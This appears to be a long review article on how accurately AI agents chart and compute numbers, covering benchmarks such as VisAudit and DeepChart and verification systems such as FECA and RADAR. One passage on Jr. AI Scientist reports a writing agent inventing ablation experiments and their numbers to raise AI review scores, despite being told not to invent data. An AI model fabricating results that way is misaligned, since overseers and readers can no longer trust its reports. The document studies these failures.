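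The all-or-nothing score probably explains much of the result for chart types. An altered value may change a single property, which the agent restores by typing the right number. But turning bars into lines can change properties of every series, all of which the agent has to restore. Even when agents knew from the instruction that the chart type was wrong, they achieved full recovery only 37.5% of the time. So most of the difficulty lay in making the repair or satisfying the grader, rather than noticing the flaw.

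That explanation doesn't account for missing legends. When the instruction described the flaw, agents fully repaired missing legends about as often as altered values (67.5% and 68.2%). When the instruction didn't describe the flaw, the grading was just as strict, but the full-repair rate fell to 32.5% for legends and only to 52.9% for values.

Part of this contrast arises because an agent told that the legend is missing has nothing left to find, while one told that a value is wrong must still find which value. A rough calculation can allow for this. If agents repair 67.5% of the missing legends they notice, they must have noticed about 48% of them (32.5/67.5). They must have noticed at least the 53% of altered values that they repaired, and perhaps as many as 78% (52.9/68.2). On these assumptions, they noticed altered values at least as often as missing legends.

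The wording of the task may be one reason. Agents are told that at least one thing about the chart contradicts the table or the summary, as a bar of 75 does when the table gives 47. A missing legend is an omission, so an agent that looks only for contradictions can overlook it. An instruction to check that readers can identify every series might well raise the rate.

Wrong titles are at the other extreme. Liu and colleagues planted them only where the summary contains the original title word for word, so the agent can compare the two titles and copy the right one. Whether the evidence directly contradicts the flaw seems to matter more here than whether the flaw is numerical or structural.

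Altered values are also unusually easy to check, because the agent can compare the numbers in the plotting script with the correct ones in the table and never has to measure a bar. Without the script, measurement does cause errors. Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave about real charts and attributed ten to misjudging the size of bars, slices or other marks.

VisAudit therefore contradicts the general claim that numbers are harder to check than structure, but only for large errors that an agent can find by comparing a script with a table. The agents were also checking charts they hadn't drawn, and models are often worse at finding their own errors than those of others. Even under these favourable conditions, the agents failed to repair nearly half of the altered values, although every altered value was wrong by a factor of at least 1.6.

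### Did the agents use the source table?

Liu and colleagues also removed one piece of evidence at a time from the track with hidden flaws. The table gives full recovery on all 1,900 charts.

| Evidence removed | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 27.7 |
| Source table | 38.8 | 24.5 |
| Text summary | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Plotting script | 9.4 | 10.2 |

Without the script, the agent had to redraw the chart from scratch, and full preservation fell below 1% for both models. More surprisingly, Gemma lost only 0.9 points without the source table, and Qwen lost 3.2.

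One possible explanation is that the agents compare the chart with the prose description, which is easier to read, and seldom check the table row by row. This would be worrying, since users who ask for a chart normally supply a table, not a description of the finished figure.

The other reading is that the agents didn't need the table because the summary repeats it. In their prompt for generating the summaries, Kondic and colleagues asked for the title, axes, chart type and colours, and for "the exact data values presented". The median summary in VisAudit is 285 words, and the median table has only 13 rows and four columns, so a summary often has room for most of the numbers. An agent without the table could still find South's 47 in the text.

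The large drop without the summary doesn't clearly favour the first reading, even though the agents did badly while they still had the table. Agents can't get the right title, chart type or colours from a table, and it only sometimes contains the right axis label. If all four of these kinds of flaw require the summary, and the charts with several flaws combine the ten kinds at random, about 34% of the 1,900 charts would contain no flaw that requires the summary.

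If the agents repaired those charts as often as before and none of the others, full recovery would fall to about 13% for Gemma and 9% for Qwen, almost exactly the measured rates. If the table always supplied the right axis label, the predictions would be about 18% and 13%. The estimate is crude, partly because Liu and colleagues excluded some combinations of flaws. Still, it suggests the summary could account for most of the drop even if the agents used the table well.

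The second reading therefore seems more likely, although some neglect is possible. Even when told that one plotted value didn't match the table, the agents failed to repair about a third of the altered values. Researchers could test which reading is right by removing only the numbers from the summaries. If the agents then repaired far fewer altered values with the table still available, they would have been relying on the prose.

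## DeepChart: wrong numbers that enter before the chart is drawn

The agents in VisAudit could compare each chart with a correct source table. But people who want a chart often have only long documents, so the agent has to find the numbers and build the table itself.

DeepChart, an August 2026 benchmark by Tang and colleagues, measures how often models get the numbers wrong before they draw anything. Its 1,482 tasks use scientific papers, US companies' annual filings and market reports about start-ups. One task is to chart Amazon's cash conversion cycle (roughly the number of days between paying suppliers and collecting money from customers) from 2016 to 2024. The model has to find the figures in several filings and average them over each year. It then has to calculate how long Amazon takes to sell its stock, collect payment and pay its suppliers, and combine the results.

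Every task has three stages:

1. Extraction: the model finds the source values in the documents and writes them into a Python script.
2. Derivation: the same script computes the values to plot and saves them in a file with the source values.
3. Drawing: the model receives the file and the request, but not the documents, and writes a second script that draws the chart.

At the drawing stage, the model can't notice that it copied a wrong figure, because it no longer has the documents.

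### A growth rate from the wrong year

Suppose the company with the two plants publishes a report that gives their output for three years, in thousands of tonnes.

| Plant | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 32 | 40 | 52 |
| South | 40 | 35 | 47 |

A user asks for a bar chart of each plant's growth in 2025. The correct growth rates are (52 − 40)/40 = 30% for North and (47 − 35)/35 = 34.3% for South. But the agent copies the 2023 column and labels it 2024, so it gets (52 − 32)/32 = 62.5% for North and (47 − 40)/40 = 17.5% for South. It draws two bars of exactly these heights, with a clear title and correct labels. The chart shows North growing more than three times as fast as South, when South grew slightly faster.

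The agent could also produce this chart by copying all three columns correctly but using 2023 as the base year in its formula. The error is then in derivation rather than extraction, and different checks can find it.

| Check | Wrong column copied | Wrong column used in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Run the scripts | No | No |
| Look at the finished chart | No | No |
| Compare the bars with the computed rates | No | No |
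| Recompute the rates from the extracted values | No | Yes |
| Compare the extracted values with the report | Yes | No |
| Recompute the rates from the report | Yes | Yes |

Reading a chart's specification makes the third check exact, but here that check only confirms that the agent drew the 62.5% it had computed. The last check covers both cases, as long as whoever recomputes the rates doesn't pick the wrong year again. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on company filings, similarly distinguishes using the wrong period from applying a wrong formula to correct values.

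Models do make this mistake. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on computing indicators from the full financial statements of Chinese companies. In one case, a Gemini model had to compute the percentage change in a company's net assets from the same date a year earlier. The balance sheet had columns only for the end of the period and the start of the year, so the year-earlier figure was in another report. The model used the start-of-year figure and answered −3.25% instead of −4.22%.

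Wrong periods were also the main cause of failure in *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026), which had agents look up 500 figures in a financial database. The best agent got 46 wrong, 29 of them because it confused periods. For example, the database labels the fiscal year that ended in March 2023 as 2022, so an agent that asked for 2023 received the wrong year's revenue. Repeating the query would have returned the same number. Kim and Huang work for the company that runs the database, and other databases label years differently, so the share of such errors may differ elsewhere.

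### How DeepChart scores the stages

A program compares the numbers in the model's file with reference numbers that experts prepared. It does this separately for source and derived values. Two numbers match if they differ by at most 0.01%, and the program uses each number only once. The score for each set of values is

F1 = 2 × matches / (numbers in the model's set + numbers in the reference set).

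It is 1 if the two sets are identical, and both missing and superfluous numbers lower it.

The visual score is the average share of yes-or-no questions that a chart passes. For each task, Gemini 3 Pro writes about 8 to 13 questions based on the reference chart, and a smaller vision-language model answers them from the image of the new chart. The questions cover the requested chart type and layout, readability, and relationships such as which of two bars is higher. Gemini is instructed to avoid exact values in the relationship questions. The smaller model gave the same answer as human graders 94% of the time, so the score seems a sound measure of what the questions cover.

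If the drawing script produces no image, the task counts against the execution rate and gets a visual score of zero. If the data file is missing, both sets of values score zero.

The execution rate would count the wrong-year chart as a success. If one of ten visual questions asked whether South's bar was higher than North's, the chart would fail that question and score 0.9. Its score for derived values would be zero, because neither 62.5 nor 17.5 is in the reference.

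Its score for source values would be too high. The reference contains 40, 52, 35 and 47, and the agent extracted 32, 52, 40 and 47. Only 52 and 47 are right, but the program ignores labels, so it matches South's 40 from 2023 with North's 40 from 2024 and awards 0.75. For the same reason, an agent that swapped the two plants' growth rates would get full marks for derived values.

The matching can also be too strict. If the reference for South is the unrounded 34.2857%, an agent gets no credit for saving 34.29 or for writing the rate as 0.342857. Tang and colleagues therefore describe the scores as approximate.

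### What the models got wrong

Tang and colleagues tested eight models on each kind of document. The table gives the averages.

| Documents | Execution rate | Visual score | Source values | Derived values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, experimental data only | 0.572 | 0.409 | 0.691 | 0.236 |
| Papers, full text | 0.567 | 0.412 | 0.601 | 0.208 |
| Filings, relevant tables only | 0.700 | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.249 |
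| Filings, tables with nearby text | 0.706 | 0.384 | 0.366 | 0.217 |
| Filings, full text (50 tasks) | 0.540 | 0.269 | 0.167 | 0.139 |
| Market reports | 0.782 | 0.447 | 0.149 | 0.276 |

On market reports, the models produced an image for 78% of the tasks, but they scored only 0.149 on source values and 0.276 on derived values. Their visual score was 0.447, which is on a different scale. That score counts missing images as zero, so the charts they did produce passed about 57% of their questions (0.447/0.782).

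The derived values probably scored higher than the source values they came from because F1 penalises omissions. The reports often require hundreds of source values, and a model that records only some of them can still compute several of the plotted values correctly. So a score of 0.149 doesn't mean the models misread 85% of the figures. But some errors were clearly selection mistakes. In one published case, a model plotted the first entities the report mentioned instead of the top-ranked ones the user had asked for.

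On academic tasks that provided only the experimental data, the models extracted source values fairly well (0.691) but derived few of the right values from them (0.236). These tasks often require statistics such as standard errors and p-values. In one failure, a model extracted the data correctly but left the statistical analysis incomplete. The strict matching probably also accounts for some of the gap, since two reasonable statistical methods can give slightly different results.

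Not knowing the right formula is another likely cause of derivation errors. Tong and colleagues had models fill in tables with about eight financial values on average, and counted a table as correct only if every value was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 71% of the tables right when the request included the formulas and 38% when it didn't. But some financial indicators have several accepted definitions, so an answer that differs from the reference isn't always wrong.

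Full filings lowered all three scores compared with the relevant tables alone. The filings averaged about 700,000 tokens (word fragments), and Tang and colleagues shortened any input that was too long for a model, so some models never received figures they needed. The two Gemini models, which accept unusually long inputs, lost only about 0.06 on source values, while every other model lost more than half its score. Long documents can also cause errors when nothing is missing. Each filing covers two or three years, so the researchers left out filings that overlapped. In one published failure, a model wrongly treated the years of the remaining filings as the years the data covered.

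Execution rate was a poor guide to accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a chart for all 50 tasks but scored 0.17 for source values and 0.12 for derived values. Gemini 3 Pro produced a chart for only 23 tasks but scored higher on both, at 0.44 and 0.32.

DeepChart measures how often models make errors but not how often they catch them, because each model wrote each script once, without seeing an error message or its own chart. Most of the models date from late 2025, and Tang and colleagues set their reasoning effort to low where they could, so current agents should do better.

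### Correction rounds on official statistics

An earlier study, *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues, 2025), tested an agent that did revise its charts. The researchers wrote 25 requests for charts of data from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistical office. Eight models wrote a script in a single attempt, using the names of the table's columns, one sample row and a description. The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7, could also open the data, run code and look at the chart. It had up to 25 rounds to correct its work and could stop once it judged that the chart was valid and matched the request.

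The researchers graded every result by hand against 22 yes-or-no criteria.

| Visual clarity (8) | Code (7) | Data (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct horizontal axis | Correct imports | Suitable chart type |
| Correct vertical axis | Code runs | Right columns |
| Clear axis labels | Right columns | Correct filtering |
| Good use of colour | Correct filtering | Correct aggregation |
| Accurate legend | No hard-coded values | Accurate subset |
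| Good scaling | Request fully handled | Missing values handled |
| Correct marks | No redundant steps | Request fully covered |
| Readable layout | | |

They converted each group of criteria to a score out of 10.

| | Visual clarity | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, single attempt (average) | 6.5 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5, single attempt | 6.90 | 8.23 | 6.69 |
| o1, single attempt | 7.50 | 8.97 | 7.37 |
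| o1 with design guidance | 7.80 | 8.91 | 7.03 |
| Claude 3.7 with correction rounds | 8.90 | 9.83 | 9.43 |
| Claude 3.7 with correction rounds and guidance | 9.05 | 9.71 | 9.43 |

In single attempts, the average score was lowest for data, slightly below visual clarity. Advice on chart design, which included a checklist for the model to assess its own output, made o1's charts clearer but didn't improve its data score.

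With correction rounds, Claude 3.7 scored 2.7 points higher on data and 2.0 points higher on visual clarity than Claude 3.5 did in a single attempt. Suleymanli and colleagues didn't test Claude 3.7 in a single attempt, so part of the gain may come from the newer model. The agent could also inspect the data before writing any code. Several models without that access guessed column names or mishandled date formats, and an agent can avoid such errors by opening the file, without checking its answer. There are no scores for individual rounds to separate these effects, so the larger gain on data is only weak evidence that the agent corrected its numbers at least as well as its layout.

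A high data score doesn't guarantee correct values either. One request was for the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in the Caribbean Netherlands. In its single attempt, Claude 3.5 averaged all the regions together, so its chart didn't show that distribution. The chart still met five of the seven data criteria, seven of the eight visual criteria and all seven code criteria, including the one for correct filtering.

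The source table could also be wrong. A search program chose the table for each request, and it ranked the correct one first for only 36% of the questions. The researchers used the top result every time, though when it wasn't the correct table, they considered it a good alternative in most cases. If the table is unsuitable, the agent can select, filter and aggregate its values correctly and still draw the wrong numbers.

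Suleymanli and colleagues also warn that the agent's charts became more complex, which their criteria didn't take into account. Asked to compare foreign and domestic turnover for all sectors, the agent spent seven rounds on a chart that averages turnover indices across industrial sectors. It added 12-month moving averages and shaded two economic crises, which gave it more derived values to get right. The average is also questionable. If the agent gave every sector equal weight, small industries count as much as large ones, and the lines don't show turnover for industry as a whole. The agent couldn't detect this by looking at the chart again, because the chart doesn't show the weights.

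## Verifying the charts in web research reports

A deep research system is an agent that answers an open-ended question by searching the web in several rounds and writing a long report with citations. Some also chart the numbers they find. The models in DeepChart got many numbers wrong even though they received the right documents. A deep research system must also find the documents itself, and the numbers it needs may not be on the web.

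*CogGen* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a short plan for each chart in a web research report, giving its title, type, axes, data source and purpose. A second agent turns the plan into plotting code, and a browser draws the chart. The system then checks the plotted values against its knowledge base of material collected from the web.

One published plan describes a bar chart of the estimated adoption of several AI technologies in restaurants, including chatbots and robotics. A web page could easily discuss both without giving an adoption figure for either, but the model that draws the chart still has to give each bar a height.

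### What verification left unsupported

In October 2026, Yue, Guo and colleagues measured how much verification helps in *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*. They built a pipeline that follows CogGen's verification design and doesn't change a chart's plan after writing it. The verifier could correct a value if the evidence assigned to the chart contained the right one, but it couldn't search again.

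In a random sample of 20 reports, the assigned evidence supported 11.1% of the plotted values before verification and 19.2% afterwards. Verification therefore reduced the share of unsupported values by only about one eleventh, to 80.8%.

Under the paper's audit rules, a value has support if the source gives the same measure for the same entity and period, and the two numbers differ by no more than 10% after conversion to the same unit. This tolerance is generous, because if a chart showed South's 2025 output as 51 instead of 47, the value would pass.

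The 80.8% combines failures of detection with failures of repair, since the verifier may have detected many unsupported values but had nothing to replace them with.

An unsupported value is one that the assigned evidence doesn't back up. It may still be true, because the model may remember it from training or have read it on a page assigned to another chart, so the share of unsupported values is not the share of false values. For example, suppose a company's own table gives South's output as 47. If a chart shows 47 but cites a page that mentions only North, the value is unsupported but true. If the chart shows 74 and cites the company's table, the source contradicts the value.

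Tian and colleagues report that verification helped CogGen itself much more, reducing the rate of hallucinated chart data from 67% to 28%. Part of the difference may be because CogGen's verifier can draw on the whole knowledge base, while Yue and colleagues count only the evidence assigned to the chart.

Yue and colleagues also tried an idealised filter that kept a chart only if they could trace every plotted value to the retrieved evidence. This left no unsupported values, but the number of charts per report fell 76%, from 6.00 to 1.45. The surviving charts probably plotted fewer values than average, since they made up 24% of all charts but contained only supported values, which were 19% of all plotted values.

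An AI judge's rating of how well the reports used visuals fell from 2.82 to 1.73 out of 5, but its overall rating fell only from 3.09 to 2.91. For a user who needs correct numbers, that seems an acceptable loss. But a filter can only delete a chart, even when a slightly different chart would have been fully supported.

### Changing the plan to fit the evidence

The remedy that Yue and colleagues propose, Frame-Evidence Co-Adaptation (FECA), lets the search results change the plan before the system draws anything.

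1. The system searches for pages about the topic, drafts an outline and picks out questions that a chart could help answer. For each question, it writes an initial plan that names the quantity to plot, how to organise it and what range of data to include.
2. It searches for data that fit the plan and copies the values from the pages without modifying them.
3. A language model checks whether this evidence covers everything in the plan. If so, the system accepts the plan.
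4. Otherwise, a model revises the plan to suit the evidence but keeps the original question, and the system searches again. The model also sees the plans that have already failed, so that it doesn't repeat them. If it can't find a new plan, or if four rounds pass without an accepted one, the system drops the chart.
5. The system locks the accepted plan and its values. The models that design and draw the chart can choose its form and fix rendering errors, but they can't change or add a number.
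6. The system rewrites the claims in the outline to match the evidence, then writes the report.

For example, a user might ask how the output of the two plants has changed, and the initial plan might call for yearly figures from 2016 to 2025. If the search finds figures only for 2023 to 2025, a fixed plan leaves 14 of the 20 bars without evidence. FECA can shorten the period to three years and draw six bars, all with sources.

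On real topics, the system accepted 24.5% of its initial plans after the first search and another 54.1% after at least one revision. It dropped the remaining 21.4%.

Locking the numbers stops a model from altering them while it draws, but doesn't help if the system copied the wrong column. It also seems to rule out calculations, since every plotted number has to appear in a source. The system could chart the plants' growth rates only if somebody had already published them. This avoids calculation errors but excludes some useful charts.

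### How well the remedy worked

Yue and colleagues compared FECA with six other systems on 100 research topics. Three specialise in illustrated reports: CogGen, Multimodal DeepResearcher and TVIR, which Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) introduced in *TVIR*. The other three were the general research agent EvoScientist and the commercial deep research services of OpenAI and Perplexity.

GPT-5.4 read each number off each finished chart and looked for it in the source given with that chart. If the source didn't show whether the number was correct, GPT-5.4 searched the web. The table gives the outcomes as percentages of all plotted values.

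| | Source confirms | Source contradicts | Web search confirms | Web search contradicts | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FECA | 82.7 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| OpenAI | 60.7 | 10.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 21.5 |
| Perplexity | 56.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 31.2 |
| TVIR | 32.0 | 11.0 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 44.8 |
| EvoScientist | 28.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 20.2 | 49.6 |
| Multimodal DeepResearcher | 8.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 12.4 | 76.8 |
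| CogGen | 5.6 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 81.0 |

GPT-5.4 confirmed 86% of the values in FECA's charts, compared with 63% for OpenAI's service and 9% for CogGen. FECA's rate was higher than that of OpenAI's service even though it drew more charts (863 versus 265) and plotted more values in each (an average of 21 versus about four). But a typical FECA chart still contained about three values that GPT-5.4 couldn't confirm.

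All the systems except the two commercial ones ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, so they would probably do better with current models.

The table also helps show how many unsupported values are false. For CogGen, the web search confirmed 3.8% of all values, contradicted 8.6% and found nothing about 81.0%. So about 70% of the unsupported values the search could settle were wrong. The same calculation gives 91% for Multimodal DeepResearcher and 29% for FECA. These rates may not hold for the values GPT-5.4 found nothing about, some of which may be quantities nobody has published.

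Most of FECA's advantage over the other systems probably comes from copying values from sources and dropping charts without evidence. A version with one search and no revisions had 77.7% of its values confirmed, more than any competing system, but drew only 3.2 charts per report. Extra searches without revisions raised the number of charts to 4.5 but lowered the confirmed share to 70.3%. The full system drew 8.6 charts per report, so revising plans mainly helped it keep many more charts.

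Going from one round to four increased token use per report by 58%, from 812,000 to 1.28 million, while the number of charts nearly tripled. Yue and colleagues give no token counts for the competing systems. Tian and colleagues report about 5 million tokens per report for CogGen, but they let it collect evidence differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

An AI judge gave FECA's reports 3.89 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.40 for CogGen's and 3.82 for OpenAI's. Multimodal DeepResearcher scored highest, at 3.90, although GPT-5.4 could confirm fewer than 10% of its plotted values. A good overall rating therefore doesn't show that the numbers in a report have sources.

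### Did people agree with the audit?

Three graduate students compared pairs of reports on 20 topics without knowing which system had written them. The table shows the number of topics for each majority verdict on numerical fidelity.

| FECA compared with | FECA better | Tied | FECA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal DeepResearcher | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| TVIR | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Like GPT-5.4, the students found FECA much more accurate than the first two systems. But they saw little difference between FECA and OpenAI's service, which scored 23 percentage points lower than FECA in the audit. The students may have overlooked unsupported values, or GPT-5.4 may have judged OpenAI's charts too harshly. A human check of GPT-5.4's verdicts on individual values could have settled the question, but Yue and colleagues don't report one.

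FECA's result is another reason for caution. The system is supposed to copy every value from a source, yet GPT-5.4 found no evidence for 12.3% of them. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the system may occasionally include unsupported numbers. But GPT-5.4 may also have misread some charts, as vision-language models often do, or overlooked evidence on long web pages.

### Counting only contradictions

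TVIR's chart-drawing agent checks its data earlier than CogGen does. It looks for numbers on the web, checks that they are authentic and agree across sources, and only then writes the plotting code. It also keeps the web addresses of the data.

Ma and colleagues evaluate finished reports with a measure called chart-source consistency. GPT-5.2 compares each chart with the pages it cites and counts the contradictions. A chart with no contradictions gets 10 points, and each contradiction lowers the score by one point, down to a minimum of 1. A chart without usable references gets 0. The average is converted to a score out of 100.

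This rule can rank charts in the opposite order from the audit that Yue and colleagues use. Suppose a page gives the two plants' output only for 2024 and 2025. The table shows the scores for three possible charts, assuming that GPT-5.2 applies the rule literally.

| Chart | Consistency score | Values that the cited page supports |
|---|---|---|
| Output for 2021–2025, with four correct values from the page and six invented ones for the earlier years | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |
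| Output for 2024 and 2025, with South's last value as 74 instead of 47 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Output for 2024 and 2025, all correct, but without a citation | 0 of 10 | None, though a web search may confirm all four |

The chart with six invented values gets full marks because the page gives no figures for those years that could contradict them.

A checker that counts only contradictions, not missing evidence, avoids flagging correct values when text extraction misses a table or an image on a web page. But the rule also rewards a system for citing pages that contain few numbers, since such pages can't contradict much.

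The effect could be large in practice. In the audit by Yue and colleagues, TVIR's charts had about six values each, and their sources contradicted 11% of the values and confirmed only 32%. With about 0.7 contradictions per chart, the charts would still score over 90 out of 100 for consistency.

In their own tests, Ma and colleagues ran TVIR with three newer models, which scored between 77 and 79. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search scored 67, Perplexity's service scored 8, and Grok 4.1's scored 6. A chart with usable references gets at least 10 out of 100 even if it contradicts them, so many of the reports from the two lowest-scoring services must have lacked charts or usable references. The measure therefore mixes two different faults, contradicting a source and failing to cite one.

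Ma and colleagues compared their automated scores with ratings from 20 human annotators, whose preferences between pairs of reports matched the automated visual scores 81% of the time. But the visual score is an average of five measures, four of which concern features such as captions and layout, so the comparison doesn't validate the consistency check in particular.

### Reviewers that see only the manuscript

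When an AI system runs experiments and writes a paper about them, the evidence for its numbers is in result files rather than on web pages. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen when AI reviewers don't see those files. The Jr. AI Scientist system starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, tests it and writes a new paper. AI reviewers comment on the draft, and a writing agent revises it.

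When a reviewer complained that the paper had too few ablation studies, which test a method with parts removed or settings changed, the writing agent often invented some, including their numbers, and the review score then rose. The reviewers couldn't detect this because they saw only the manuscript. To catch it, a person would have had to compare the paper with all the result files.

Miyai and colleagues told the writing agent not to invent data, but it still tended to do so unless it also received detailed results in a structured summary. They also had a program convert the ablation results into tables for the paper, which greatly reduced copying errors. Like FECA's lock, this gives the language model fewer chances to change a number. The final papers still described some additional experiments that the system had never run.

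The reviewers' scores were also unreliable for choosing between papers. Miyai and colleagues generated six papers from one of their starting points and selected one that DeepReviewer, a separate AI reviewer, had scored 6 out of 10. Papers that scored 6.25 and 6.50 contained more invented numbers and claims. This is only a handful of papers, but the result is consistent with the high quality ratings given to Multimodal DeepResearcher's unsupported charts.

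Miyai and colleagues suggest giving reviewers the code and data as well. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that keeps the records such a review needs. It links each research idea to passages in earlier papers, and each result to the code and settings that produced it. Before an experiment, the system lists the comparisons and output files a claim will require. Separate agents inspect the outputs before the work continues.

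These links can expose errors that a comparison of numbers would miss. In one run of an older system, AI-Scientist-v2, the agent proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it. The score may have been copied correctly, but it belonged to a different model from the one the paper described.

Wang and colleagues audited XCIENTIST and three other systems on three research tasks. They distinguished "drifted" claims, which the records contradict, from claims that are unverifiable because records are missing. The table totals their results for claims about experimental findings.

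| | Claims | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 137 | 129 | 1 | 7 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 59 | 44 | 4 | 11 |
| EvoScientist | 56 | 38 | 0 | 18 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 56 | 31 | 2 | 23 |

XCIENTIST's main advantage was that far fewer of its claims were unverifiable. Confirmed contradictions were rare for every system, and EvoScientist had none. Wang and colleagues developed XCIENTIST themselves, and each system made different claims, so the table doesn't prove that XCIENTIST's conclusions are more accurate.

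They then had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on all 198 claims that the audit had left unverifiable, including claims about earlier papers and about the code. It found support for 135 and contradictions for 35, and 28 remained unverifiable. So about 79% of the claims it could settle were supported, whereas most of CogGen's unsupported values that a web search could settle were wrong. One likely reason is that many of these claims described work the systems had done but documented poorly. How suspicious readers should be of a number without a source therefore depends on how the system produced it.

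Human reviewers checked 20 of the audit's verdicts and kept 14. They changed five from unverifiable to supported after finding further records, and one from contradicted to supported after clarifying the claim about an earlier paper. All six changes favoured the systems, so the automated audit may have been somewhat too strict, although the reviewers had access to evidence that the audit wasn't given.

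## Data-analysis agents and answers that are wrong without an error message

A data-analysis agent can usually reopen the files that contain all its evidence. Its numbers can still go wrong before it draws or writes anything, as in DeepChart, because it has to decide which rows to use, how to combine tables and what to calculate, and a wrong decision rarely stops the code from running.

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, describe an agent that reviews its work after every step for this reason. They criticise an earlier system for treating successful execution as the only sign of correctness. DS-STAR works in a loop:

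1. For each data file, an analyser writes and runs a script that prints what the file contains, such as its column names.
2. A planner reads these descriptions and the question, and proposes one simple step.
3. A coder turns the plan into a script. The system runs it and repairs any crash.
4. A verifier reads the question, the plan, the script and its output, and answers yes or no to whether the work is enough to answer the question.
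5. If the verifier says no, a router decides whether the plan lacks a step or contains a wrong one. If a step is wrong, the router deletes it and everything after it, and the planner continues from there.

The loop ends when the verifier returns a yes or after 20 rounds, at which point DS-STAR outputs whatever it has. The main experiments use Gemini 2.5 Pro for all these roles.

Nam and colleagues tested the parts on DABStep, a benchmark of 450 questions about payment data. The table gives the share of its 378 hard questions that each version answered correctly.

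| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without an agent | 12.7% |
| DS-STAR | 45.2% |
| No file descriptions | 27.0% |
| Whole plan written at once and accepted if the code runs | 34.7% |
| No router, so the plan can only grow | 39.9% |
| Verifier runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model | 42.6% |
| Verifier sees only the question and the plan | 43.9% |

Accepting any code that ran lowered the score by about 10 points, although that version also lost the step-by-step planning. In the last row, the verifier was given neither the code nor its output, so it couldn't detect a wrong number, yet the score fell by only 1.3 points, or five questions. The verifier therefore seems to help mostly by judging whether the plan is complete.

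In one published run, the verdict of DS-STAR's verifier also didn't depend on the number, whatever the right answer was. DS-STAR had to work out how a merchant's fees for February 2023 would change if the rate in one fee rule went from 60 to 99. In round 3, its script multiplied the difference of 39 by €686.48 of payments and divided by 10,000, which gives €2.68. The verifier judged this insufficient. It rejected the same €2.68 in round 4, then accepted it in round 5, when a longer script produced it.

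### The errors that remained

In September 2026, Yan and colleagues ran DS-STAR with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 tasks from DABStep and two other data-analysis benchmarks, KramaBench and DA-Code. They audited the 580 runs that scored zero. DS-STAR had delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a problem in 405 of them, which is 69.8% of the audited runs and about 38% of all tasks. It delivered nothing in another 84.

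The verifier may not have approved all 405 answers, because DS-STAR also returns an answer when it runs out of rounds. The count excludes partly wrong answers on KramaBench and DA-Code, which give partial credit.

In one task, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. Suppose they show a company's largest customers in each of two years, with sales in millions of euros.

| Rank | Customer, 2024 | Sales, 2024 | Customer, 2025 | Sales, 2025 |
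|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | 9 | Birch | 10 |
| 2 | Birch | 8 | Ash | 9 |
| 3 | Cedar | 6 | Elm | 7 |
| 4 | Elm | 4 | Cedar | 5 |
| 5 | Fir | 3 | Oak | 4 |

This is the correct result, with five rows that pair the customers by rank. But the agent merged the two rankings without specifying a key to match their rows, so the software combined every row of one ranking with every row of the other, producing 25 rows. Ash's sales for 2024 appear five times, next to Birch, Ash, Elm, Cedar and Oak, and only five of the 25 rows pair customers of equal rank.

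Nothing crashes, the columns have the right names, and every cell contains a true value. But each value appears five times, so if the agent then adds up sales for 2024, it gets 150 million instead of 30 million. The average is still the correct 6 million because every value is repeated equally often, so a plausibility check on the average would find nothing wrong.

### Checking an operation before it runs

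Yan and colleagues built a system called RADAR to catch errors of this kind. The agent can't run arbitrary code and must submit each operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a database query, in a fixed form that names the inputs. RADAR records what each operation returned, including the number of rows.

Before running a query, RADAR checks it against a list of rules. It skips any rule that can't interpret the query or that needs observations missing from the records. For each remaining rule, it compares the query with the records. If they conflict, RADAR blocks the query and gives the agent a description of the conflict, the observations that reveal it and instructions for revising the query. If it finds no conflict, it runs the query.

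In the ranking example, the records show that both inputs have five rows, and the query has no condition for pairing them. RADAR doesn't run the query until the agent adds a condition or states that the query should return every combination. On the actual task, the agent then paired the entries by rank.

Another rule checks the values in filters. Suppose a user asks about sales in the United States, and the agent keeps only rows where the country is "United States". If the file uses "USA", the query runs but finds no rows, and the agent may report sales of zero.

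RADAR rejects the filter only if it has a complete list of the values in that column. Let d be the number of distinct values in the column, L the list that RADAR obtained and τ the longest list it accepts. Empty cells don't count. The list is complete if

0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d.

The list has no duplicates and exactly as many entries as the column has distinct values. If the complete list is "USA" and "Canada", then d is 2 and no row can match a filter for "United States", so RADAR rejects the filter and shows the agent the two values.

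If the agent has seen only the first 20 rows, "United States" could still appear in a later row. Its absence from the preview is no evidence that the filter is wrong, and rejecting such filters would raise many false alarms on large files. RADAR therefore lets the query run.

Even with a complete list, the rule can reject a correct filter. If the company sold nothing in France, for example, the rule would still reject a filter for France. This does little harm, because the agent can see from the list that France is missing and answer zero.

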